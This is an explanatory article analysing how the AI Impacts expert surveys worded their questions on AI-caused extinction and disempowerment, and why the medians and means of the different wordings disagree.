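# How the AI Impacts expert surveys worded their questions about AI catastrophe, and why the answers differ

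## The surveys and the four questions

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) asks people who publish research on artificial intelligence when machines will match human abilities and how good or bad the consequences will be. AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads, ran the survey in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and has published results from all four waves, most recently in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*.

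The most quoted figure concerns the worst case, a catastrophe on the scale of human extinction. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that AI Impacts asked about this in four different wordings in 2023. Three drew a median answer of 5%, and the fourth drew 10%, even though it described a narrower event. The fourth wording asked only about catastrophe caused by human inability to control advanced AI systems, while one of the 5% wordings asked about catastrophe from AI advances of any kind. Taken at face value, these answers mean the researchers thought one route to disaster was twice as likely as all the routes combined. The same two wordings had drawn the same two medians in 2022.

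### Who answered

AI Impacts selects its experts by where they have published rather than by reputation. It collects authors' names from recent papers at leading AI venues, looks for their email addresses and writes to them individually. In 2016 and 2022 the venues were NeurIPS and ICML, two major machine-learning conferences.

AI Impacts counts 352 respondents to the 2016 wave, whose results appeared in 2018 as *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. The response rate was somewhat higher than in 2023, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's method. For the 2022 wave, AI Impacts listed everyone who had published at the two conferences in 2021 and randomly split the list with another research team that was running its own survey. It contacted about 4,271 people from its share. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) reports that 738 of them replied, some only in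 part, for a response rate of 17%.

The 2023 wave was much larger. AI Impacts added three conferences (ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) and a journal (JMLR), and it offered every participant $50 after a pilot in which the paid group responded at a clearly higher rate than the unpaid one. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that 20,066 emails went out, 1,607 bounced or failed, and 2,778 people at the remaining 18,459 addresses answered at least one question, a response rate of 15%. This is higher than the rate of around 10% that an older analysis of 199 surveys, cited by Grace and colleagues, would predict for a mailing of this size.

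The venues added in 2023 seem not to have made that survey much harder to compare with the 2022 one. People who had published at NeurIPS or ICML made up 58% of the 2023 participants, and Grace and colleagues found their opinions very similar to those of the full sample. The two waves differed more in how many respondents finished the survey, which was 73% in 2022 and 95% in 2023.

On 31 October 2025, *FAQ* (Grace, 2025) still listed the 2024 survey results as coming soon, and AI Impacts has since released them. The survey had 1,580 respondents. AI Impacts describes it as the largest survey of AI researchers at the time, which is hard to reconcile with the 2,778 respondents to its own 2023 survey. The puzzle about question wording comes from the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

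### What they were asked

One of the four questions depends on a technical term, high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Respondents read that HLMI exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The instructions were to ignore tasks in which being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury, and to "think feasibility, not adoption". HLMI could therefore exist even if people still held most jobs, out of habit or because the law required it. Despite this demanding definition, the combined forecast of the 2023 respondents gave HLMI a 50% chance of being feasible by 2047.

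The oldest of the four questions is the only one that mentions HLMI. Respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and split 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". For each of the other three questions, they give a single probability.

| Label | What the respondent estimates | First asked | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
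| Five-way question | The chance that the long-run impact of HLMI is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" | 2016 | 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023 |
| General extinction question | The chance that future AI advances cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 2022 | 5% in 2022 and 2023 |
| Control question | The chance that human inability to control future advanced AI systems causes the same outcome | 2022 | 10% in 2022 and 2023 |
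| Hundred-year question | The chance that future AI advances cause the same outcome within the next 100 years | 2023 | 5% in 2023 |

### Who saw which version

In 2023 nearly everyone answered the five-way question. At the end of the survey, each person also received one of the three extinction questions at random. About half (1,321 people) answered the general extinction question, and about a quarter each answered the control question (661) and the hundred-year question (655). The 2022 groups were far smaller because AI Impacts asked only some participants the extinction questions. That year 149 people answered the general extinction question and 162 answered the control question.

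Grace and colleagues varied the wording on purpose, to learn how much different scenarios worried respondents and how much the phrasing alone could change their answers. Giving each person a single version suits the second aim well, because someone who sees two versions can adjust the second answer to fit the first.

The price is that nobody answered both the general extinction question and the control question. No individual researcher is on record as giving 5% to the wide event and 10% to the narrow one. The gap lies between two groups of different people, and what makes the groups comparable is that chance formed them: with enough people in each, their opinions should be nearly the same on average. (This makes the groups resemble each other. It cannot make them resemble the researchers who ignored the invitation.)

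The 2022 survey assigned questions at random, except that people who had taken part in the 2016 survey, or in a similar one that another team ran in 2019, received the questions they had seen before. This probably matters little here, since the extinction questions were new to the ESPAI in 2022 and the 2016 participants had no earlier version to repeat.

### Median, mean and share at 10% or more

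Accounts of the ESPAI often cite three statistics, which can change in quite different ways. Suppose nine researchers answer one of the questions with 0, 0, 1, 2, 5, 10, 10, 20 and 60%.

The median is the middle answer, here the fifth, which is 5%. The mean is the sum of the answers divided by the number of respondents, here 108 divided by 9, or 12%. The share at 10% or more is the percentage of respondents who gave an answer that high, here four of the nine, or 44%.

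If the person in the middle says 10% rather than 5%, the median doubles to 10%, the mean rises from 12% to about 12.6%, and the share at 10% or more rises to five in nine, or 56%. If the most worried person goes from 60% to 100% instead, the mean rises by more than four points and the median doesn't change.

People who estimate a small probability tend to write round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% with nothing in between. It reaches 10% as soon as more than half of the group answers 10% or higher. In 2023, 47% of respondents answered 10% or higher to the general extinction question, and 51% did so for the control question. A fairly small shift in opinion around the middle of the group can therefore double the median.

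The words "or more" also affect the share. Grace and colleagues mostly write of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, but in one passage they write of a chance greater than 10%. Counting only answers above 10% would cut the share of the nine invented researchers from 44% to 22%, because two of them answered exactly 10%. The published numbers are consistent only with "at least 10%". If 51% of the people who saw the control question had answered above 10%, the median would have been above 10% too, but it was 10%.

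### When one event contains another

Two events are nested when one of them cannot happen without the other. The narrower event can then never be the more probable of the two. If A is the narrower event and B the wider one, the probability of B consists of two parts:

P(B) = P(A) + P(B happens without A)

The last term cannot be negative, so P(A) is at most P(B).

The control question covers only catastrophes caused by people losing control of AI systems. The general extinction question covers those and also catastrophes that AI advances bring about while people remain in control, for instance because somebody uses an obedient AI to build a weapon that kills nearly everyone. A researcher who gives 6% to disaster through loss of control and 3% to disaster by every other route therefore has to give 9% to the general question. Answering 10% to the control question and 5% to the general one would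 imply an impossible probability of minus 5% for the other routes.

AI Impacts noticed the problem when the medians first came out in this order, and wrote that the control question was more specific and therefore "necessarily less probable". Strictly, it could be equally probable, because someone who can think of no way for AI to end humanity other than the one in the control question can consistently give both questions the same number.

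The hundred-year question is also a special case of the general one, since anything that happens within a century also happens at some time. The rule doesn't determine whether the control question or the hundred-year question should get the higher probability, because loss of control could come more than a century from now, and a catastrophe within the century could have another cause. Nor does the rule apply to comparisons between the five-way question and the other three, because the five-way answers assume that HLMI will exist, and a probability under an assumption can be higher or lower than the probability without it. The five-way question also includes outcomes that are extremely bad in some way other than extinction or disempowerment.

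All of this applies only to the beliefs of a single person. AI Impacts pointed out that different random subsets of respondents had received the two questions, so the two groups' answers did not logically have to be consistent with each other. It suggested that the reversed medians might be due to noise or to the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how well it fits a mental picture.

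The point about logic is correct, but the rule still limits how the groups' answers can differ. If every researcher in the pool obeyed it, each would give the control question a probability no higher than the general one, so the pool's median for the control question would be no higher either. The share answering 10% or more would also be no higher, because anyone who gives at least 10% to the narrow event must give at least 10% to the wide one. Two random groups from such a pool could show the reverse order only through sampling error, meaning chance differences in who was assigned to each group.

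Chance can produce larger differences between small groups than between large ones. If half of the pool would answer 10% or more to either question, the 2023 groups, with 1,321 and 661 people, would differ by less than about five percentage points in 95% of random draws. For the 2022 groups, with 149 and 162 people, the margin is about eleven points. The 2023 gap between 47% and 51% falls just inside its margin, so chance could explain it on this measure. The control question had the higher median in both waves, which makes chance a less plausible explanation, though the small 2022 groups add only a little evidence.

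AI Impacts relies on the rule for nested events when it combines the versions. It argues that if one random group's median is 5% for the next hundred years, the median researcher must give at least 5% to the same catastrophe at any time. It makes the same argument from the control question and again concludes that the figure is at least 5%. This inference is sound for the pool from which the groups were drawn, as long as the researchers' beliefs are coherent. But the control question had a median of 10%, so by the same reasoning the median for catastrophe from AI advances of any kind should be at least 10%. The 1,321 people who answered the question about AI advances of any kind in 2023 had a median of 5%.

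## "Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)": the question asked since 2016

In the five-way question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist and estimate how positive or negative its overall impact on humanity will be "in the long run". They split 100% among five outcomes. The best is "extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing)" and the worst is "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Between these come "on balance good", "on balance bad" and, in the middle, "more or less neutral". Only the best and the worst come with examples. AI Impacts used the same text in 2016, 2022 and 2023.

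The format is older than the ESPAI. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) report asking four groups of experts almost the same question in 2012 and 2013. They labeled the worst outcome "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and gave no explanation in brackets for the best. Bostrom uses "existential catastrophe" to mean an event that ends humanity or permanently ruins its prospects, so extinction is only one kind.

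The ESPAI team replaced this technical term with a plain example, human extinction. It also set a higher standard for HLMI, which Müller and Bostrom had defined as a machine able to do "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". According to AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), the team worried that people had taken the older definition to mean a fairly low level of performance.

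### The answers in three waves

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) gives only medians for the 2016 answers. AI Impacts published both medians and means for the 559 answers from 2022 and the 2,704 answers from 2023.

| Outcome | Median 2016 | Median 2022 | Median 2023 | Mean 2022 | Mean 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good | 20% | 10% | 10% | 24% | 23% |
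| On balance good | 25% | 20% | 25% | 26% | 29% |
| More or less neutral | 20% | 15% | 20% | 18% | 21% |
| On balance bad | 10% | 10% | 15% | 17% | 18% |
| Extremely bad | 5% | 5% | 5% | 14% | 9% |
| Sum | 80% | 60% | 75% | 99% | 100% |

The means add up to 100%, apart from rounding, because each respondent's five answers do. The medians add up to much less. This can happen because each median is calculated separately, and the respondent in the middle for one outcome may be near the extreme for another. Suppose three researchers split 100% among good, neutral and bad outcomes. The first answers 80, 10 and 10, the second 10, 80 and 10, and the third 10, 10 and 80. The median for each outcome is 10%, so the medians add up to 30%, while the means are 33.3% each and add up to 100%.

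A column of medians therefore doesn't describe any single researcher's opinion, and the 40 percentage points missing from the 2022 column don't belong to a sixth outcome. The 5% for "extremely bad" is only the middle answer when the researchers' answers for that outcome are ranked. AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) warns against the common misreading that about 5% of researchers expect an extremely bad outcome.

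Grace and colleagues found that 64% of respondents in 2023 gave some probability to both the "extremely good" and "extremely bad" outcomes. Although 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, 48% of this group still gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 5%. Among those who thought bad outcomes were more likely, 59% gave "extremely good" at least 5%.

### A steady median and a falling mean

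Between 2022 and 2023, the mean probability given to "extremely bad" fell from 14% to 9%, and the share of respondents who answered 10% or more fell from 48% to 38%. The median stayed at 5%, which can happen when answers differ only above and below the middle one. Suppose five researchers answer 0, 0, 5, 15 and 50%, and a year later five others answer 0, 2, 5, 8 and 30%. The mean drops from 14% to 9% and the number who answer 10% or more drops from two to one, but the median is 5% both times.

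The 2022 answers varied widely. A quarter of respondents put "extremely bad" at 0%, and nearly half put it at 10% or more. AI Impacts reports that 9% gave it at least 50%, up from 3% in 2016. Those 9% account for at least 4.5 percentage points of the 14% mean (9% × 50%).

The 2022 median of 5% also came close to being 10%. The median of 559 answers is the 280th, and about 268 people answered 10% or higher. If about a dozen of the others had answered 10%, the median would have doubled. The 2023 median was much more secure, since about 325 people would have had to change their answers to 10% or higher to raise it to 10%. According to AI Impacts, 58% of respondents that year gave "extremely bad" at least 5%. Since 38% gave at least 10%, about a fifth of all answers were at least 5% but below 10%, and the median was among them.

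The constant 5% is therefore poor evidence that opinion didn't change. Researchers seem to have become more pessimistic between 2016 and 2022, when the median for "extremely good" halved and the share of researchers giving very high answers for "extremely bad" tripled. In 2023 the means moved slightly away from both extremes. Increases in "on balance good" and "more or less neutral" matched most of the drop in "extremely bad", and the combined mean for the two bad outcomes fell from 31% to 27%.

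Chance is unlikely to explain the ten-point fall in the share answering 10% or more. If opinions hadn't changed, 95% of differences between random samples of these sizes would be smaller than about four and a half percentage points. A change in who answered is harder to rule out. In 2022, 559 of the 738 participants (76%) answered this question, compared with 2,704 of 2,778 (97%) in 2023, when it was the only question in the survey that people couldn't skip. Nobody knows how the people who didn't answer in 2022 would have responded, but if most of them had little interest in the long-run future and little fear of it, the 2022 mean was too high and part of the fall doesn't reflect a change in opinion.

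### How bad is "extremely bad"?

The phrase "e.g. human extinction" can be read in two ways. Extinction could be the standard, so that an outcome belongs in the worst category only if it is about as bad as extinction. Or it could be just one example of something extremely bad, so that the category also includes disasters that humanity survives. A permanent worldwide dictatorship might count under either reading, but a war that kills a billion people and leaves the rest to rebuild would probably count only under the second.

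The example at the other end of the scale, rapid growth in human flourishing, makes the second reading more natural. Such growth is very good but far from the best future anyone has imagined, so it can't be the standard that every extremely good outcome must reach. Someone who reads "e.g." the same way at both ends will treat extinction as an illustration too. But extinction is close to the worst thing that can happen to humanity, so a respondent may reasonably feel that the example suggests the category is meant for outcomes nearly as bad.

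The choice matters because the scale has only two bad categories. A respondent who expects something much worse than "on balance bad" but much milder than extinction has to pick one of them. If most such respondents pick "extremely bad", the 5% median includes a good deal of probability for disasters short of extinction. If most pick "on balance bad", the median is close to an estimate for extinction and comparably bad outcomes. The number of categories can also shift the answers, an effect psychologists call partition dependence.

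Those who ran the surveys have used both readings. In its summary of the 2016 results, AI Impacts wrote that the median researcher saw a one in twenty chance of AI "being extremely bad on net". Further down the same list, the 5% referred to outcomes near the level of human extinction. (AI Impacts added there that the figure might turn out to reflect people's clumsiness with small probabilities.)

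In 2022 AI Impacts added two questions that explicitly mention extinction and disempowerment, to find out what respondents had meant by "extremely bad". The median answers were 5% and 10%, so AI Impacts guessed that much of the "extremely bad" category referred to disasters on the scale of extinction. Grace and colleagues later drew a similar conclusion, hedged with "might". The inference is fairly weak. Two sets of answers can share a median of 5% because 5% is a popular round number, and nobody asked respondents directly which outcomes they had put in the worst category. Asking the same people how much of their "extremely bad" figure stood for extinction would have given a much better answer.

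"In the long run" is also vague. Other questions in the same survey specified a period, such as two years or thirty years after HLMI arrives, but this one leaves each respondent to choose. Suppose a researcher expects HLMI to bring eighty years of poverty and upheaval, followed by thousands of years of prosperity. The researcher could defend answering "extremely bad" if "humanity" means the people alive today, or "extremely good" if it includes all the generations to come.

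The time horizon a respondent chooses also affects how they class a disaster that humanity survives. Over a longer period, humanity has more time to recover, and a terrible century makes up a smaller share of the whole. But extinction leaves no later generations to make up for it. A respondent with a very long horizon may therefore reserve the worst category for extinction and other permanent losses, even if they don't read "e.g. human extinction" as a strict standard.

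### What assuming HLMI does to the number

The answers to the five-way question are conditional probabilities: they state how likely an outcome is if HLMI exists at some point. To get from there to a person's overall probability of an extremely bad outcome from AI, one also has to know how likely that person thinks HLMI is, and how much danger the person sees in a world without it. Call the extremely bad outcome D. Then:

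P(D) = P(HLMI) × P(D if HLMI) + P(no HLMI) × P(D if no HLMI)

Two researchers could both give HLMI a 60% chance of ever existing and answer 5% to the five-way question, yet differ on the overall probability of D. If the first sees a 1% chance of D in a world without HLMI, the overall probability is 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 1%, or 3.4%. The second might believe that weaker AI could cause a catastrophe before HLMI arrives, and so prevent it from arriving. If that researcher sees a 10% chance of D in a world without HLMI, the overall probability is 7%.

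The colleague's view is plausible. A reader who commented on AI Impacts' post about the 2023 survey also objected that AI could kill everyone before anyone observed HLMI. For example, somebody could design a pandemic with the help of a fairly limited AI system. If it wiped out humanity before HLMI existed, the five-way question would not cover it.

The assumption can also inflate answers. A sceptic might think that HLMI has only a 2% chance of ever existing, but that if it did, there would be a 40% chance of an extremely bad outcome. The survey records 40%, although the sceptic's overall estimate of the danger from HLMI is 0.8%. That answer counts as much towards the median and the mean as one from a researcher who is sure that HLMI is coming.

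It is hard to tell from the published forecasts how many sceptics of this kind took part, because each person's answers about dates are fitted to a curve that eventually reaches 100%, which rules out the view that HLMI may never come. When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which HLMI would be as likely as not, only 4% of their respondents ticked "never". Their HLMI was easier to achieve, so the figure among ESPAI respondents could be higher. Still, if most researchers think HLMI is likely eventually, assuming that it will arrive changes most answers only a little, and mainly excludes disasters that happen before it does.

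Respondents also have to assume a date for HLMI, because the question gives none. Machines that surpass people in ten years might arrive in a much less prepared world than machines that do so in two hundred. Respondents in 2023 may have had a nearer future in mind than those in 2022, since the combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047. The definition of HLMI concerns only what machines could do, so respondents also have to guess how widely people would use them before judging the impact.

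### A median of 2% in 2019

Between the 2016 and 2022 waves, another team asked a similar group of people to use the same scale and got a lower median. For *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) wrote to all 2,652 authors from the 2018 meetings of ICML and NeurIPS and received 524 responses (20%), most of them in autumn 2019. A technical error had removed some questions from part of the survey, so they sent out a corrected version in March 2020. They also wrote to the 352 people who had answered the 2016 ESPAI, and 84 replied.

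The question about long-run impact drew 373 answers from the two samples together, so the 2% figure is based on far fewer than 524 people. The medians, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", were 20%, 27%, 16%, 10% and 2%, and the mean for "extremely bad" was 7%. About 11% of respondents put all their probability on the two good outcomes, which Zhang and colleagues thought might be a sign of overconfidence.

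The five outcomes and two examples matched those of the ESPAI, but the new respondents saw a different definition of HLMI, in which the H stood for "human-level".

| | ESPAI: high-level machine intelligence | New respondents in 2019: human-level machine intelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks | Every task | More than 90% of economically relevant tasks, taken from O*NET, a dataset of the tasks in current occupations |
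| Who does them | Unaided machines | Machines collectively |
| How well | Better than human workers | Better than the median person paid to do the task in 2019 |
| At what cost | More cheaply than human workers | No condition |
| What to ignore | Aspects of tasks where being human is an advantage in itself | Tasks that law or culture restricts to humans |

The 2019 definition is easier to meet. Machines could satisfy it even if people remained better at up to a tenth of the tasks and the machines cost more than the workers they outperformed. Respondents may have given a lower probability of disaster because they were assuming weaker machines. That would be reasonable for a researcher who thinks that only machines better than people at everything could end humanity.

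The evidence for this explanation is thin, though. The 2% median combines answers to both definitions, because the people Zhang and colleagues recontacted from the 2016 ESPAI saw the old one. Before combining the two samples, Zhang and colleagues scored the outcomes from +2 for "extremely good" to −2 for "extremely bad" and weighted each score by the probability a respondent gave that outcome. They found no significant difference between respondents who saw the old definition and those who saw the new one.

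This doesn't rule out an effect of the definition either. At most 84 people in the pool had seen the old wording, so the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The average score is also a poor guide to the probability of the worst outcome. Someone who gives 60% to "on balance good" and 40% to "more or less neutral" scores 0.6, but so does someone who gives 40% to "extremely good", 50% to "more or less neutral" and 10% to "extremely bad". The probability of "extremely bad" could therefore have fallen between 2016 and 2019 even though the average score did not differ significantly (0.52 in 2016 and 0.59 in 2019).

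Even a clear difference between the two samples would have been hard to interpret, because the definition respondents saw depended on whether they had taken part in the ESPAI before, rather than being randomly assigned. Compared with the ESPAI waves, the 2019 survey also had mostly different respondents, took place in a different year, and included questions about immigration and the ethics and governance of AI. When AI Impacts published its 2022 results, it mentioned the 2% and warned that much of the 2019 data was not directly comparable with its own, given how strongly wording had affected answers elsewhere in the surveys.

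Müller and Bostrom's older survey shows that the answer can depend heavily on who responds. All respondents saw the same definition of HLMI, which was even weaker than a standard of "every task", but the mean probability of an existential catastrophe was 24% among people who had attended conferences on artificial general intelligence, 18% among participants in a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, 8% among the most cited authors in the field and 6% among members of the Greek AI association. The groups were small, with 26 to 72 respondents each. But a weak definition of HLMI evidently doesn't guarantee a low number, and the means of these groups differ much more than the means of 2019 and 2023 (7% and 9%).

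Respondents also may not keep closely to the definition they are given. In 2016 some people forecast HLMI and others forecast the full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. AI Impacts noted that HLMI logically can't come before full automation, since occupations are made up of tasks. Yet Grace and colleagues found in that wave that the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of HLMI within 45 years and of full automation within 122 years. If many respondents picture something less than "every task" when they read about HLMI, they may understand the two definitions more similarly than the wording suggests. Randomly assigning respondents in one survey to one definition or the other would show how much of the gap between 2% and 5% comes from the definition.

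## "Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment"

Katja Grace added the general extinction question in 2022 because the five-way question left open how bad an "extremely bad" outcome had to be. Grace (2022) presented the first results in *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* and explained that the older wording "seemed ambiguous in retrospect".

The new question asks what probability respondents give to future advances in AI "causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

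The outcome is deliberately broader than extinction. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace explains that the team was interested in futures that are "effectively the end of humanity", even if some people are still alive. These would presumably include a world in which AI systems hold all the power and the surviving humans can never regain any of it.

The median answer was 5% in both waves. The mean was 15.7% among the 149 people who answered in 2022 and 16.2% among the 1,321 who answered in 2023.

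The mean is much higher than the median because some respondents gave high answers. Half of the 2023 respondents answered 5% or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27% for the overall mean to be 16.2%. Grace and colleagues also report an interquartile range, the width of the band containing the middle half of the answers, of 19 percentage points. The lower edge of that band must lie between 0 and 5%, so the upper edge lies between 19 and 24%. About a quarter of the respondents therefore gave a probability of roughly one in five or more.

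### One number for two outcomes

Each answer is the sum of two probabilities:

answer = P(extinction) + P(permanent disempowerment without extinction)

If AI systems take power and humanity later dies out, that counts once, as extinction. Suppose three researchers all answer 10%. One gives 9% to extinction and 1% to disempowerment, another gives 1% and 9%, and the third gives 5% to each. The survey records 10% for all three, so no analysis of the data can recover the difference.

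The answers give only an upper limit on the probability of literal extinction. A respondent's probability for extinction alone can't be higher than their answer, so the median among these respondents was at most 5% and the mean at most 16.2%. The results would be the same if every respondent had assigned all of that probability to humanity surviving in a powerless state.

Grace suspects that extinction makes up a small part of the total. The *FAQ* lists uncertainty about the size of that part among the survey's main limitations, where Grace also cites "some evidence that the fraction is low". Some respondents mentioned risks other than extinction in write-in comments, and according to a footnote, a number of the comments described outcomes in the "similarly bad or disempowering" category. Grace also has the anecdotal impression that AI researchers often seem more concerned about other issues.

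This isn't much to base a proportion on. AI Impacts doesn't say how many comments of each kind it received, and only a random subset of respondents saw the open-ended questions. People may also use a comment box mainly for things the form leaves out. Someone who fears extinction has little reason to repeat it after a question that mentions it, whereas someone who fears a permanent dictatorship run by machines may want to spell that out. And a researcher who worries more about inequality than about extinction could still have meant only extinction by an answer of 5%.

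The comments do suggest that some respondents were thinking about outcomes other than extinction, which is reason enough not to call the result a "risk of extinction". Grace also considers that label misleading, and points out that "extinction" and "disempowerment" may bring different causes to mind, which would make it more so. For instance, a respondent might associate extinction with an engineered virus and disempowerment with a gradual handover of decisions to machines.

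Other surveys have asked about extinction alone. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey by Karger and others, in which AI experts gave a median of 3% for AI causing human extinction by 2100. Subtracting this from the ESPAI's 5% would not give a reliable estimate for disempowerment, because the respondents were different people, their question had a deadline, and the 95% confidence interval around their median ran from about 0.5% to 10%. The ESPAI could have measured the difference directly by asking for a separate probability for each outcome.

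### What the equal medians show

AI Impacts inferred from the similar medians that much of the probability people gave to "extremely bad" outcomes was for disasters on the scale of extinction. In 2022 Grace took the similarity as a sign that people who answered the five-way question had not been "catastrophizing merely disastrous AI outcomes".

For a single person, the reasoning can work. Suppose that every outcome covered by the general extinction question also counts as extremely bad, and that HLMI is certain to arrive. Then:

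P(extremely bad) = P(extinction or disempowerment) + P(extremely bad in some milder way)

Someone who answers 5% to both questions has nothing left over for the milder disasters.

However, respondents may not sort outcomes this way. For example, a researcher might give a 5% chance to a war that kills billions of people but from which humanity recovers, and another 5% to a future in which AI systems permanently run everything and look after people fairly well. In the five-way question, the researcher would put the war under "extremely bad" and the loss of power under "on balance bad". In the general extinction question, only the loss of power would count. The researcher would therefore give 5% both for "extremely bad" and for the extinction question, but the two answers would refer to different events.

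The medians could also match because respondents remembered their earlier answers. The median respondent finished the 2023 survey in about 16 minutes, so someone who had put 5% on "extremely bad" might well have written 5% again at the end, for consistency or to save effort.

In some groups the medians don't match. Among people who took their first degree in Asia, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5% for "extremely bad" but 10% for the extinction questions. Among people who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal" about the subject, the medians were 5% and 9%. The extinction figures seem to combine all three wordings, including the control question, which had a higher median, so the mismatch is only weak evidence against the inference. Still, it would be odd if "extremely bad" meant extinction to researchers from one continent and something else to researchers from another, so equal medians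 are probably a poor test of what people meant.

The means are a bigger problem. AI Impacts also published the five-way mean for 2016, which allows a comparison across all three waves.

| Question | Statistic | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-way question, "extremely bad" | Median | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Five-way question, "extremely bad" | Mean | 9% | 14% | 9% |
| General extinction question | Median | Not asked | 5% | 5% |
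| General extinction question | Mean | Not asked | 15.7% | 16.2% |

In 2023, the mean answer was 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes and 16.2%, or 1.8 times as high, for extinction and disempowerment. "Extremely bad" seems to be the wider category, since extinction is only an example of it. If the general extinction question covered only part of that category, its mean should not be higher.

Unlike medians, means also allow a conclusion about individuals here, because the average difference between people's two answers equals the difference between the two averages. AI Impacts chose at random who received the general extinction question, so those 1,321 people should have averaged about 9% on the five-way question as well. Their answers to the general extinction question were therefore about seven percentage points higher on average, give or take a point or so for sampling error. Since no one's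 two answers can differ by more than 100 points, at least about 7% of these people must have given extinction or disempowerment a higher number than "extremely bad". The true share is probably much larger.

Most of the difference comes from the more worried respondents. According to the preprint by Grace and colleagues, one in ten respondents gave "extremely bad" a probability of at least 25%. For the general extinction question, about one in four answered 19% or more. Any explanation of the gap has to account for why so many people gave high answers to the extinction question but not to the "extremely bad" one.

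### Disempowerment that isn't "extremely bad"

Some respondents may expect people to lose power permanently without thinking this would be extremely bad. Humans could be rich, healthy and safe in a world where machines make every important decision. One researcher might consider that as bad as extinction, and another might call it "on balance bad" or even "more or less neutral".

The 2023 figures are consistent with this explanation. The mean for "on balance bad" was 18%, and if about seven of those points stood for permanent disempowerment, they would account for the gap between 9% and 16.2%. The write-in comments also fit, although nobody has reported how bad the people who mentioned disempowerment thought it would be.

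A future in which people live comfortably but AI systems control everything fits the wording less well. The question covers only disempowerment that is "similarly permanent and severe", which most naturally means comparable to extinction. Respondents who judge severity by how much people suffer would exclude this future, while those who judge it by how much power people lose could include it.

If milder disempowerment accounts for the whole gap, at least 7.2 of the 16.2 points, or 44% of the average answer, would refer to outcomes that respondents did not consider extremely bad. That would be a problem for AI Impacts' inference, because AI Impacts introduced the new question to check whether answers to the old one included lesser disasters, and answers to the new one would include them too.

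### Catastrophe without HLMI

Unlike the five-way question, the general extinction question also covers catastrophes that weaker AI causes before HLMI arrives. A researcher who takes that danger seriously can answer the general extinction question with a higher probability without contradicting themselves.

If a respondent considers all such catastrophes extremely bad, those in futures with HLMI can add no more to their general answer than their figure for "extremely bad", however likely they think HLMI is. That figure averages 9%, so the other 7.2 percentage points of the average general answer would have to come from futures that never contain HLMI.

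If a researcher's answers match the two means and they give HLMI an 80% chance of ever existing, futures with HLMI contribute at most 7.2 percentage points (0.8 × 9%) to the risk. The remaining 9 points must come from the 20% of futures without HLMI, so AI would have to cause a catastrophe in nearly half of those.

This is conceivable, because a catastrophe could itself prevent HLMI from arriving, and researchers clearly worry about misuse of less capable systems. Grace and colleagues found that 73% considered it a substantial or extreme concern that AI might let dangerous groups make powerful tools such as engineered viruses. But people can be very concerned about an engineered virus without expecting it to end humanity. For this explanation to account for the whole gap, the average respondent would have to see about as much danger in AI that never reaches human level at every task as in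 AI that does. Some researchers may hold that view, but it would be surprising if the average researcher did.

### Five boxes and one blank

The five-way question also has five boxes, while the general extinction question has one blank. This difference alone could change people's answers through partition dependence.

Fox and Clemen (2005) found in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people's estimates lean towards an even split among whatever events a form lists. They attribute this to people starting with the same probability for every listed event, which they call an "ignorance prior", and then adjusting too little for what they believe.

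For example, people can be asked for the chance that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, or for the chance that the hottest day next week will be Sunday. Both questions describe the same event, but people tend to think of two possibilities for the first (it will or it won't) and seven for the second (one for each day). An even split gives Sunday a chance of 1/2 in the first case and 1/7, or about 14%, in the second. In four studies with pairs of questions like these, estimates leaned towards the even split that the wording suggested. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, a later replication, supported the effect but found it more nuanced and dependent on context than expected.

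An even split is 20% each across five boxes, but 50% each for a single blank, where the catastrophe either happens or doesn't. Partition dependence, the pull toward an even split, would therefore raise answers to the general extinction question more than answers for "extremely bad", which is the direction of the gap.

A simple formula gives an idea of the size. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* models an estimate as a weighted mix of the person's underlying judgment and the even split:

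estimate = w × even split + (1 − w) × underlying judgment

Suppose that respondents had the same events in mind for both questions, that their underlying judgment averaged 5.5%, and that the weight w was 0.24. The formula then gives:

- five boxes: 0.24 × 20% + 0.76 × 5.5% = 9%
- one blank: 0.24 × 50% + 0.76 × 5.5% = 16.2%

Both results match the 2023 means, but this is weak evidence for the formula, because two adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any pair of means. The formula also doesn't fit the individual answers. If everyone gave the even split a weight of 0.24, nobody could answer less than 12% to the general extinction question (0.24 × 50%), even if they thought the catastrophe impossible, but at least half of the respondents answered 5% or less.

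So if partition dependence played a part, it must have affected some people much more than others. Perhaps some respondents had no idea what to say, and put about 20% in the worst of the five boxes and later 50% in the single blank. Their two answers would differ by 30 points, so they would have to make up 24% of the group to produce the whole 7.2-point gap. But the upper edge of the middle band was at most 24%, and only about a quarter of respondents gave answers above it. Nearly all the high answers would therefore have to come from people who were guessing rather than people who were worried. A smaller number of guessers is more believable. If 8% of respondents did this, they would account for 2.4 of the 7.2 points.

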